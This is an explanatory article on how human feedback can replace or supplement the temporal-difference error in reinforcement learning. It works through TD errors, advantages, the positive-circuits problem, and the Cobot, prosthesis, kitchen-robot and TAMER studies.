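# Human feedback in place of, or alongside, the temporal-difference error in reinforcement learning

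## The temporal-difference error and the places where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings, and receives a number, called the reward, that grades what happened. Many algorithms improve the agent using the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the difference between the agent's prediction and what a step actually brought. A person watching the agent can also supply a signal by rating its actions, correcting them or taking the controls. Algorithms differ in where they use that signal, and these differences reflect a disagreement about what people mean when they give it.

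Temporal-difference learning began as a way to do without a teacher. Sutton, who published the first formal results on it in 1988, wrote that an advantage of learning to predict is that the training examples come directly from ordinary sensory input and "no special supervisor or teacher is required". The main argument for bringing a teacher back is that rewards can provide too little guidance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards as central obstacles to efficient learning. For example, a robot arm may get its only reward after it has reached for, grasped and placed an object, whereas a person can comment on the reach itself.

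### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a; the environment then moves it to a next state s′ and gives a reward r. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. In this game, the state is the image on the screen or the last few images, the actions are the avatar's moves, and the reward is the game score.

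The agent's policy is the rule by which it acts, usually a probability for each action in each state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, and since some tasks never end, "the long run" needs a definition. The usual one is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent has some incentive to reach it sooner. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic, meaning that only the next reward counts. This case matters for human feedback because a person's rating may already take the future into account, and an algorithm that adds up future ratings would then count the future twice.

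The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy from there on. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the policy picks evenly between two actions worth 6 and 2. Then V is 4, and the advantages are +2 and −2. If the agent then learns to take the better action every time, V rises to 6 and that action's advantage falls to 0, although its value is still 6. So a trainer, the person who watches and gives feedback, would keep praising a good habit if they rate by action value, but would stop once the habit has formed if they rate by advantage.

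### The TD error and what it corrects

The agent does not know V. It keeps an estimate, and the TD error tests that estimate against one step of experience:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

For example, an agent in a state that it values at 4 acts, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state that it values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the step was worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 rather than the expected 4, so δ = 1.5. The agent then adds the error times the learning rate to V(s), so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 4 to 4.15. A step that turns out exactly as predicted gives an error of zero and leaves the estimate unchanged.

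The 5 in that sum is an estimate. Updating an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn after every step. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, updates only after the episode (one complete run of the task) ends, using the actual return. This avoids relying on another estimate, but the return is a sum of many random rewards, so it varies a lot from run to run.

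Bootstrapping can make learning unstable. *Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a counterexample, due to Baird, with seven states. Every reward is zero and the value function can represent the right answer exactly, yet TD learning drives the parameters toward infinity. This instability can arise when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation (a neural network, say, in place of a table of values) and data from a policy other than the one the agent is evaluating. A human rating that replaces the TD error contains no value estimate, so it cannot cause this kind of instability.

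Q-learning applies the same idea to action values. After each step it computes

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and it adds a fraction of δ to Q(s,a). *Reinforcement Learning* works through a column of three squares, with a reward of 1 for stepping down from the lowest square into the goal and nothing anywhere else. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. In the first episode the agent wanders until it happens to step into the goal, and the value of "down" in the lowest square becomes 1. In the second, "down" in the middle square leads to a square now worth 1, so its value becomes 0.9. Only in the third episode does the value of "down" in the top square move, to 0.81.

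It took three episodes for one reward to affect the value estimate three squares back. This is a small example of the credit assignment problem, in which the reward arrives late and the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions earned it. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the long delay between actions and their effect on reward as a key source of difficulty in reinforcement learning. Value functions help because they let the agent judge an action before the reward arrives.

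An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent decisions that lets a TD error reach earlier decisions faster. The agent applies each error to all the recorded decisions, in proportion to how much of each one's record remains. The record usually shrinks at each step by a factor γλ, where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how long it lasts. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the factor is 0.72, so an error of 1.5 is applied in full to the latest decision, as 1.08 to the one before it and as 0.78 to the one before that.

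Traces are useful for human feedback because people are slow to respond. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the typical delay between an event and the feedback on it at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In that time, a robot that decides thirty times a second makes about 6 to 24 further decisions.

### Why the expected TD error is the advantage

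An actor-critic algorithm keeps the policy and the value estimate apart. The actor is the policy. In a simple version it stores a preference w(s,a) for each action in each state and turns the preferences into probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to e raised to its preference. The critic is the learned V. In the form that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, set out, a single TD error updates both:

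V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

w(s,a) ← w(s,a) + βδ

Here α and β are learning rates. If two actions have equal preferences, β = 0.1 and the error is 1.5, as above, the preference for the chosen action rises by 0.15 and its probability goes from 50% to about 54%. A negative error would have lowered both.

Nothing in the second line requires δ to come from a critic. Any number would do that is positive for actions the agent should take more often and negative for the others, and this is the opening for a person. A short derivation, which Schulman and colleagues give, shows what sort of number belongs there. Suppose V is exact for the current policy, and average the TD error over everything that can follow action a in state s:

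E[δ | s,a] = E[r + γV(s′) | s,a] − V(s)

= Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

The second line follows because Q is defined as the expected reward now plus the discounted value of continuing with the policy. Any one TD error is therefore a noisy estimate of the advantage that is correct on average. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that if a person's feedback tracks the advantage, it can replace the TD error, and the algorithm no longer needs a critic. The identity covers only TD errors from an exact critic, so only experiments with people can settle whether their ratings also average out to the advantage.

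"Exact for the current policy" is also a demanding condition. Suppose the critic's estimate is off by some amount e(s) in each state. Then

E[δ | s,a] = A(s,a) + γE[e(s′) | s,a] − e(s)

The last term is the same for every action in the state, so it does not affect the choice between them. The middle term does, because different actions lead to different next states. If the next state in the worked example is really worth 3, but the critic values it at 5 and correctly values the current state at 4, the correct error is 1 + 2.7 − 4 = −0.3. The agent should therefore become slightly less inclined to repeat the action, but the critic's overestimate makes it more inclined to do so.

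*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the value estimate is never perfect in practice, so methods that bootstrap from it follow biased estimates of the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more samples average out noise, but bias can keep an algorithm from converging, or leave it with a poor policy, however much data it gets.

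The standard remedy is to add up k steps of real rewards before bootstrapping from the value estimate. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) describes how a larger k increases variance but reduces bias from the critic. Generalized advantage estimation, proposed by Schulman and colleagues, blends all the choices of k using a weight λ. At λ = 0 it reduces to the one-step TD error, which *Subjective functions* (2025) describes as having high bias and low variance, and at λ = 1 it is the full return minus V(s). A person who knows the task may avoid this tradeoff, since they can often see at once that a move was a mistake. But people can also be systematically wrong, and then more feedback from the same person will not help.

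### Exploration, and what a person can add to it

All these corrections apply only to actions that the agent has tried. The proof that tabular Q-learning reaches the optimal values requires the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. In practice, agents explore by adding randomness to their choices. The ε-greedy rule takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. Another common rule gives every action some probability and favours those with higher Q. Neither rule can direct the agent towards reward until the agent has found some by chance. If the first reward lies behind ten right choices in a row, with four actions available each time, random choice reaches it about once in a million attempts. Montezuma's Revenge, with its very sparse rewards, is hard for this reason.

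How far people can narrow the search depends on the form of their signal. The most common form is a rating, or evaluative feedback, which is a positive or negative judgment of what the agent just did. A trainer may give it by button, speech or gesture. The agent still has to find a better action by trying, because a rating does not name one, but Najar and Chetouani note that it can stop looking once it has tried the right action and received praise for it. They also report that people who have no other channel tend to use ratings as hints about what to do next, while the algorithm applies them to the last action. In experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal, learning improved significantly when trainers got a separate channel for guidance.

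In a correction, the person goes further and names the right action after the agent has taken a wrong one. The agent doesn't have to find that action by itself, but the designer has to build a way for people to express actions, which takes more work than a pair of buttons. In a takeover, the person takes control and acts in the agent's place. The agent then visits the state-action pairs that the person prefers without having to search for them, but the trainer must be able to perform the task and must be paying attention. Some systems require less of the trainer. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe work by Saunders and co-workers in which the human only blocks catastrophic actions.

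In the fourth form, comparison, the person watches two clips of behaviour and picks the better one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the amount of feedback needed can be as little as 1% of the number of actions the agent takes, though each judgement means watching two clips. Comparison also leaves credit assignment partly undone, because judging a whole clip doesn't show which step made the difference.

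### Four places for the signal

Najar and Chetouani sort methods by the stage of learning where the signal enters: the reward, the value function, the policy or the decision. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses the same division to classify its own method. Each stage corresponds to a part of the equations above, and a mild rebuke (a rating of h = −0.25) has a different effect at each stage.

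The rating can go inside the TD error as the reward, alone or on top of the environment's own:

δ = h + γV(s′) − V(s)

This approach treats feedback as a reward like any other, so the agent should collect as much of it as it can over time. Suppose the critic's values, which now forecast future ratings, are again 4 and 5. The rebuke gives δ = −0.25 + 4.5 − 4 = +0.25, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that the trainer has just marked down, because the action leads to a state where the critic predicts high ratings. This is the correct response if the rating is a reward, but the opposite of what the trainer wanted if they meant "don't do that".

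Put in place of the TD error, the rating updates the policy directly:

w(s,a) ← w(s,a) + βh

Now the rebuke lowers the agent's preference for the action, whatever state comes next. This view treats feedback as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than the agent's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this view.

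A third option replaces the learned value with the person's judgement. The agent fits a function that predicts the trainer's rating for each state and action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Those who favour this approach, which the TAMER algorithm uses, hold that a rating already judges the action's long-run worth, so the agent doesn't need to add up or discount future ratings. Because the agent only compares predictions, it will keep choosing an action with a predicted rating of −0.25 if the predictions for all the others are −1.

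Finally, the person can step in at the choice of action, by suggesting an action, ruling some out or taking over, while the environment's reward and the TD error are computed as before. This assumes that people know what to do in a given state and that the agent can learn the action's value from the rewards that follow. Q-learning is suitable because it can learn from actions that someone else chose. Najar and Chetouani call guiding the choice of action the simplest way to use advice, since it biases exploration without changing the agent's internal variables. The drawback is that the agent learns from the person's help only through the resulting experience, so it learns nothing from that help where the environment gives no reward. Some takeover methods therefore also treat a takeover as a label that marks the person's action as good and the agent's as bad.

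An agent can learn to predict the trainer's signal and use the prediction when the trainer gives none. Najar and Chetouani call such methods model-based. TAMER works this way, whereas COACH applies each signal directly. Comparisons usually need a similar learning step because a preference between two clips doesn't assign a number to any single action. Researchers have used comparisons to learn a reward or an advantage.

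Surveys sometimes classify the same algorithm differently. Najar and Chetouani sort algorithms by where the feedback is used, and put COACH with the methods that act on the policy. Zhang and colleagues sort by what the feedback is taken to mean, and group COACH with TAMER, among the methods that read feedback as a value-like quantity. An algorithm's design fixes both, but the person giving feedback may mean something else by it. This mismatch matters because, in experiments with synthetic feedback that Zhang and colleagues cite, convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm assumed.

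## Feedback as reward: the person supplies what the TD error is computed from

The simplest way to add human feedback to reinforcement learning is to use a person's rating h as the reward in the TD error and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Several research groups built such systems between 2000 and 2011.

If a person's ratings follow a fixed rule that depends only on the state and the action, the ratings are a reward function. Q-learning, actor-critic methods and eligibility traces then work unchanged, and the proofs that some of these algorithms converge still apply. The designer also doesn't have to write the reward as code, which may be impossible. For example, nobody can specify in advance what a chat room will find funny, or how a particular amputee would like an artificial arm to move.

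The agent can also plan for future praise. Suppose a trainer gives a rating of 1 only when a robot reaches the end of a three-step corridor. TD learning gradually passes the value of that rating back to the earlier steps, so the robot learns the whole route from one rating per trip. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that this lets a trainer communicate a goal instead of approving each move. An agent that has learned the goal might find a better route than the trainer had in mind, or a new one when something blocks the old one.

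### A chat room, an artificial arm and a kitchen

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, used human feedback as the reward for Cobot, a program in the text-based chat world LambdaMOO. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other, remarking on how quiet the room was, or doing nothing. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted gestures that users already made to one another, such as hugs and spankings, as weaker feedback. Because users' tastes differ, it learned a separate value function for each user and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room.

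Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Of these users, 218 gave 20 ratings or fewer, and for the vast majority the learned policy stayed close to random choice. The method worked for some users who gave more feedback. One gave feedback 594 times and liked "roll calls", a word game in which people chime in to agree with a statement. That user's policy chose roll calls 99% of the time. Another, who gave 69 ratings, preferred social commentary, and that user's policy chose it 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice.

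Yet the average reward fell over the five months, even from these two users. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. People grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, so the preferences Cobot was learning kept changing. They also saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wished. Both behaviors violate the assumption that ratings follow a fixed rule. And because reward could fall even when Cobot did what people wanted, it was no use here as a measure of success, which is its usual role in reinforcement learning.

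If a trainer is satisfied and stops giving feedback, the harm to learning depends on how the algorithm treats silence. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, counted it as a reward of 0. Their actor-critic learned to move the elbow and wrist of a simulated arm in response to a volunteer's muscle signals. The trainer saw the target pose overlaid on the actual one and could press a key for +0.5 or −0.5. The algorithm updated every 5 milliseconds, much faster than anyone can press keys, so each press carried over into the next few updates at a rapidly fading strength. Without this, the TD error stayed high and the policy did not settle. After a person had spent less than ten minutes training it, the arm followed the target angles for most of the evaluation, including on muscle signals from a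 different day. All the signals came from one able-bodied person, so the result shows that such training can work but gives little evidence of how reliably it would work for patients.

A reward of 0 acts as a punishment once the agent has come to expect praise. If a trainer gives 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.99, V settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. If the trainer is satisfied and stops pressing the key, the next error is 0 + 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5, the same error that a punishment of −0.5 would produce in an untrained agent whose values are all zero. The actor then becomes less likely to repeat an action that the trainer was happy with. In the arm controller, a change in the trainer's feedback also widens the range of movements that the policy tries. Pilarski and colleagues consider this useful when the user's wishes have really changed, but they warn that prolonged inconsistency from the trainer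 may degrade a good policy.

Some trainers keep giving feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake, using Q-learning and a mouse-controlled rating between −1 and 1. All but one succeeded. They gave more ratings per robot action over the first three quarters of training, and in interviews they said they had done so once they realised the feedback was helping. They trained the robot in a single session and their pay depended on the result, so they had more reason to keep going than visitors to a chat room.

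The kitchen study revealed other problems. Participants could attach a rating to an object, and 15 of the 18 praised a bowl or tray sitting empty on the shelf. Leaving it there isn't a step in baking a cake, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that people were hinting at what to pick up next, which Q-learning cannot interpret. Participants also gave mostly positive ratings, 69.8% on average. Most showed this bias even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some said they believed the robot would learn better from encouragement.

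### The positive reward cycle

Generosity is a problem for an agent that adds up its ratings. Take the three-step corridor again, with a trainer who gives 1 for each step toward the goal and 0 for each step back. The discount is 0.99 and the episode ends at the goal. An agent that walks straight there earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97

and then nothing more. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns

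1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Even on the last square before the goal, finishing is worth 1, while stepping back is worth 0.99 × 50.3 ≈ 49.8. The agent steps back on every second move, though the trainer has never praised a backward step, because stepping back lets it take another forward step. The trainer would have to add a bonus of about 49 for reaching the goal to make finishing worthwhile. With γ = 1, no finite bonus would be enough.

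Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem. A circuit is a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started, and it is positive if the ratings along it add up to more than zero. The trainer in the corridor could keep the circuit from being positive by punishing each backward step as strongly as they praise each forward one. In a larger task, they would have to do the same for every possible circuit, including ones they have never seen the agent take.

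People seldom rate like this. Knox and Stone studied data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a weak car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment overall, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers were this generous to agents that could not clear ten lines a game. In a later experiment, 42 people taught an agent to find its way through a maze of 30 squares. The program fitted a reward function to each person's ratings, and 35 of the 42 functions contained at least one positive circuit. An agent that maximised the undiscounted sum of rewards from any of those 35 functions would never finish the maze. Half of the people who punished more than they praised also left a positive circuit.

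### Reward that defines a task and reward that a person hands out

A trainer's ratings are an attempt to teach a task the trainer has in mind, and they don't define that task. The trainer in the corridor was therefore not writing a reward function, even a bad one. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) describes the reward that comes with a task as poor in information but "flawless by definition". A game score, for example, may not change for thousands of steps, but the best policy is by definition the one that collects the most of it. A person's rating can be informative straight away because the person has already thought about where the action leads, but people also make mistakes, get bored and accept low standards.

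Knox and Stone therefore distinguish the learning objective, which the agent maximises, from the task objective, by which the trainer judges the result. The convergence proofs cover only the learning objective. If an algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy for the corridor ratings, the agent will end up pacing back and forth, and it will do so sooner if the algorithm learns faster.

Knox and Stone found a case in which the weaker optimiser did the task better. They added a pit to the maze, so that an episode could end in failure or success, and compared two agents with γ = 0.99. One kept nearly exact values for every square, and the other planned only from its current position. The second agent was significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times. Knox and Stone suspect its poorer planning made it less likely to discover the positive circuits.

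The proofs also require the reward function to stay fixed while the agent learns, and the bored users of LambdaMOO show how easily that condition can fail. Bahrpeyma raises the same problem for ratings added to a task reward, because the established guarantees cover fixed signals and feedback shifts during training. The main theoretical argument for treating ratings as reward is therefore weaker than it looks. The practical argument, that the agent can look ahead, still holds if designers can stop the agent from planning for endless praise.

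### What it costs to break the cycle

One remedy is to shift all the ratings down. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from each rating in the corridor, a forward step gets 0.5 and a backward step −0.5. Pacing forever then has a return of only about 0.25, against 1.49 for walking to the goal. But the size of the shift matters. If the designer subtracts 0.4, pacing again has the higher return, about 10 against 1.8. If they subtract 2, every rating is negative, and the agent does best by ending the episode with the smallest total penalty. If there is a pit one step behind the start, falling in has a return of −2, which is better than the −2.97 for walking to the goal.

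Knox and Stone reject all-negative reward for this reason. It works only if the designer knows beforehand that every way of ending the episode is good, and it prevents the trainer from deciding which endings are good. Some trainers do move toward punishment on their own. In the maze experiment, most trainers of the most far-sighted agents gave more punishment than praise. One participant reported that the agent hardly responded to reward and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." This is difficult for trainers who would rather encourage, since they have to discover the need for punishment while the agent is barely responding to them.

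Another remedy keeps the ratings unchanged but stops the episode from ending at the goal. When the agent reaches the goal, the designer moves it back to the start and lets the sum of rewards continue. In the corridor, walking straight now earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while pacing still totals 50. Adding 1 to every rating adds 100 to both totals, so the trainer's overall generosity no longer affects which is larger. With this change, Knox and Stone's agents learned the maze well at γ = 0.99, a result Knox and Stone describe as the first success with far-sighted learning from human reward.

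But those agents recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which no agent can do in a task with millions of states. Most algorithms concentrate on states near the ones they visit. When Knox and Stone switched to a planner of this type, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They again blame positive ratings. All values started at zero, so squares where the agent had been praised looked better than squares it had never seen, and it kept going back to them. The trainer could not praise moves near the goal because the agent never got that far. Starting with high values for everything would push the agent to explore, but it would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had already discouraged.

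The last option is to shorten the agent's horizon. On the final square of the corridor, stepping back is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is less than the value of 1 for finishing only when γ is below about 0.62. Designers had been shortening horizons for years, apparently without noticing the pattern. Programmed rewards are rarely used with a discount below 0.9, but Knox and Stone list 0.7 for the chat-room agent and 0.75 for the kitchen robot. The arm controller's discount was 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second ahead counted for only 13% of its value.

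A short horizon removes much of the advantage of using ratings as reward. At γ = 0.6, praise ten steps away counts for 0.6% of its value, so a trainer who comments only on arrival teaches the agent almost nothing about its first moves. The trainer has to approve the route move by move, and the agent then learns the route without learning where it leads. Knox and Stone tested this by blocking the shortest path through the maze after training, in the version without episode endings. Of the 19 agents that had learned the task at γ = 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, but none of those trained with γ below 0.9 did.

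Knox and Stone still recommended short-sighted learning for practical use, because nobody had solved the exploration problem that far-sighted agents face in large tasks. At γ = 0, the estimate of the next state's value drops out of the Q-learning error, leaving h − Q(s,a), so the agent only has to predict the trainer's rating.

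## Feedback as a verdict on an action's long-run worth: TAMER

A designer might set the discount factor to zero to avoid the problem of endless praise, but Knox and Stone (2008) had already done so in *TAMER* for a different reason. They argued that a person who rates an action has already considered where it leads, so the agent doesn't need to add up future ratings. It should learn to predict the person's rating of each action, then take the action with the highest predicted rating. TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.

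Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of checkers, where there is no reward until the game ends, so TD learning has to carry the result back move by move. A trainer can mark down a bad move at once, even if it loses no pieces, because they can see the trouble it will cause. If trainers do this, most of the credit assignment problem disappears, and the agent can use supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples. This was a conjecture, which their early results supported but did not test directly. They also meant "long-term value" loosely, and did not suppose that people calculate discounted sums.

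The algorithm only needs the ratings to put the actions available in each state in the right order. A trainer who rates three moves 1, 0.5 and −1 teaches the same choice as one who rates them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Knox and colleagues also tried predicting ratings from the state alone, but saw no appreciable learning. They point out that the trainer would then have to rank every state against every other, which is much harder than giving the best action in each state the highest rating.

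### Predicting the rating

At each step the agent checks whether the trainer has given a rating h since the step before. If so, it compares h with Ĥ(s,a), its prediction for the action it had just taken, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error. It then observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The error has the same form as the one in Q-learning, a target minus an estimate:

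Q-learning: δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

TAMER: error = h − Ĥ(s,a)

Suppose the agent predicted feedback of 0.2 and the trainer gives 1. The error is 0.8, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the prediction to 0.28. The calculation doesn't use the next state, so there is no bootstrapping.

Setting γ to zero and replacing r with h turns the first formula into the second. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, consider any further computation unnecessary because the ratings already determine a policy. In a supplement, they explain how to convert Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The programmer sets the discount factor to zero, removes the eligibility traces and random exploration, replaces the reward with the rating, and skips the update when there is no rating.

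When γ = 0, the action-value function equals the reward function, so the agent performs the same calculation whether a rating is treated as a reward or as a judgement of long-run worth. This is why Bahrpeyma can class TAMER among the methods that replace the reward, even though its designers take the second view.

Once the agent predicts the trainer's ratings correctly, the error falls to zero, but the agent keeps its prediction and its behaviour, so the trainer can stop. Because the agent skips the update when it receives no rating, silence doesn't act as a punishment, as it can in an actor-critic that counts silence as a reward of 0. But a trainer who withholds praise to show mild disapproval teaches the agent nothing. In later maze experiments, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step, whether or not the trainer had responded.

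A trainer cannot rate every action in every state of a large task, so the agent has to generalise. In Tetris, it predicts a rating from a weighted sum of features describing how a placement changes the board, such as the number of holes it leaves. If the trainer punishes one placement that leaves a hole, the predicted ratings for other placements that leave holes fall too. A few hundred ratings can therefore affect predictions in a very large number of positions.

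### Which action a rating was meant for

A Tetris trainer can rate one placement while the next piece falls. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one, and it acts about every 150 milliseconds. Several actions pass before the trainer can press a key, so Knox and Stone divided the credit for each rating among recent actions. Each action's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, given an assumed distribution of reaction times.

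For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose a rating arrives just as a step ends. That step began only 0.15 seconds ago, so it gets no credit. The step before it began 0.30 seconds ago and gets 25%, because a quarter of the assumed delays fall between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The two steps before that get 37.5% each. The agent averages its predictions for these actions, weighted by credit, and subtracts the average from the rating. If the three predictions are 0.4, 0 and 0.8, the average is

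0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.4

and a rating of 1 gives an error of 0.6. The correction to the model then draws on each action's features in proportion to its credit.

An eligibility trace also spreads a signal backwards, but it gives the most weight to the latest decision and may reach back many steps to credit the cause of a late reward. TAMER's window only has to allow for the trainer's reaction time, so it gives weight only to the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the feedback. The method relies on the trainer to account for any longer delay between an action and its consequences.

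TAMER also assumes that ratings refer to the past. Knox and colleagues describe a dog owner who shouts "No!" when the dog stares at a cupcake. The owner is reacting to what the dog seems about to do and doesn't mind the staring itself. TAMER would assign such a rating to whatever the agent had just done. Knox and Stone handled this in Mountain Car by telling trainers not to rate an action before it happened.

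### Exploration steered by the trainer

TAMER works with any rule for choosing actions, but in these experiments the agent always took the action with the highest prediction. This is normally a poor way to explore, but it works here because the trainer can push the agent away from a bad choice. Suppose all predictions start at zero. If the trainer punishes the first action, its prediction drops below zero, and the agent tries a different one next time. If the trainer praises it, its prediction rises above those of the untried actions, and the agent keeps choosing it.

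This can greatly reduce searching. If an agent must make ten right choices in a row to reach a reward, with four actions available each time, random choice succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a trainer praises every right choice and punishes every wrong one, and a wrong choice leaves the agent where it was, the agent makes at most three mistakes at each point, or thirty altogether.

But praise also stops the agent from looking for better actions. If a trainer gives 0.3 to an adequate move, unaware that a better one exists, the agent will keep choosing the adequate move. Its prediction for the better move stays at zero, and more training of the same kind won't change that. Knox and Stone accept that the agent needs some other way of exploring when there are actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't evaluate. Generalisation sometimes helps, because an unrated action may resemble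 one that the trainer has praised, but it can also do harm if a good action resembles several bad ones.

People's tendency to praise makes this problem worse. Knox and Stone told Tetris trainers that if the agent wasn't doing what they wanted, they could punish more and praise less until it made the desired move, and then reward that move heavily. This remedy restarts the search, but only a trainer who already has a better move in mind would know to use it.

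### Tetris, Mountain Car and Atari Bowling

In the 2008 Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone recruited nine trainers, five well versed in AI and four with no background in computer science. The agent chose where each piece would land, and the trainers pressed keys to approve or disapprove. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.9 lines on average. Knox and Stone found only one agent learning without a trainer that came close this early, clearing about 42 lines in its third game. It lost the skill by the fifth game and never recovered, so its designers rejected it. The version they kept cleared 5 lines in the third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games.

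Other methods eventually performed much better. A genetic algorithm, which improves policies by selection and mutation, reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the algorithm limited the agent's performance, since some of the much stronger players used the same kind of linear model. They attributed the limit either to the small, fixed-size updates or to a model that could represent a good policy but not predict ratings well. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a third, that the trainers couldn't tell a good placement from an excellent one.

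For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone had 19 people train three agents each, for 20 episodes per agent, and counted the first agent as practice. They compared the results with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. The TAMER agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They also beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, and the two performed about equally after that. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

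These comparisons count only the agent's own episodes. They leave out the fifty or more rounds of trial runs that Knox and Stone used to tune Sarsa, and they leave out the TAMER trainers' practice. Trainers from the AI field were instructed to drive the car themselves until they knew what a near-optimal route looked like. The results therefore show that a prepared person can pass on knowledge quickly, but not that the whole process takes less effort.

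Both tasks used features that a designer had picked by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from the screen. The input was the last two images, or 51,200 numbers. Before any human training, they trained part of the network to compress images from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the originals from those numbers. During human training, only a small network that took the 100 numbers as input had to learn to predict the ratings.

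They also changed how the agent used each rating. The network used a rating as the target for every action taken 0.2 to 4 seconds before it, which came to roughly 76 actions at about 20 per second. The agent also stored all the ratings and relearned from them every 10 steps, while people gave a new one about every 25 steps.

Nine people practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' own average at the game. After 15 minutes, it passed the score of a professional game tester, and six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues note that these algorithms had not produced a successful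 policy even after 50 to 100 million training steps, probably because the game gives so little reward.

An agent can outplay its trainer because judging is easier than playing. Someone may know where the ball should go and still press the key too late. An agent that beats its trainer's score therefore hasn't necessarily gone beyond the trainer's judgement. Bowling also suits the method because the result of a throw is visible soon after. Warnell and colleagues changed both the network and the reuse of ratings, so the comparison with the original TAMER doesn't show how much each change contributed.

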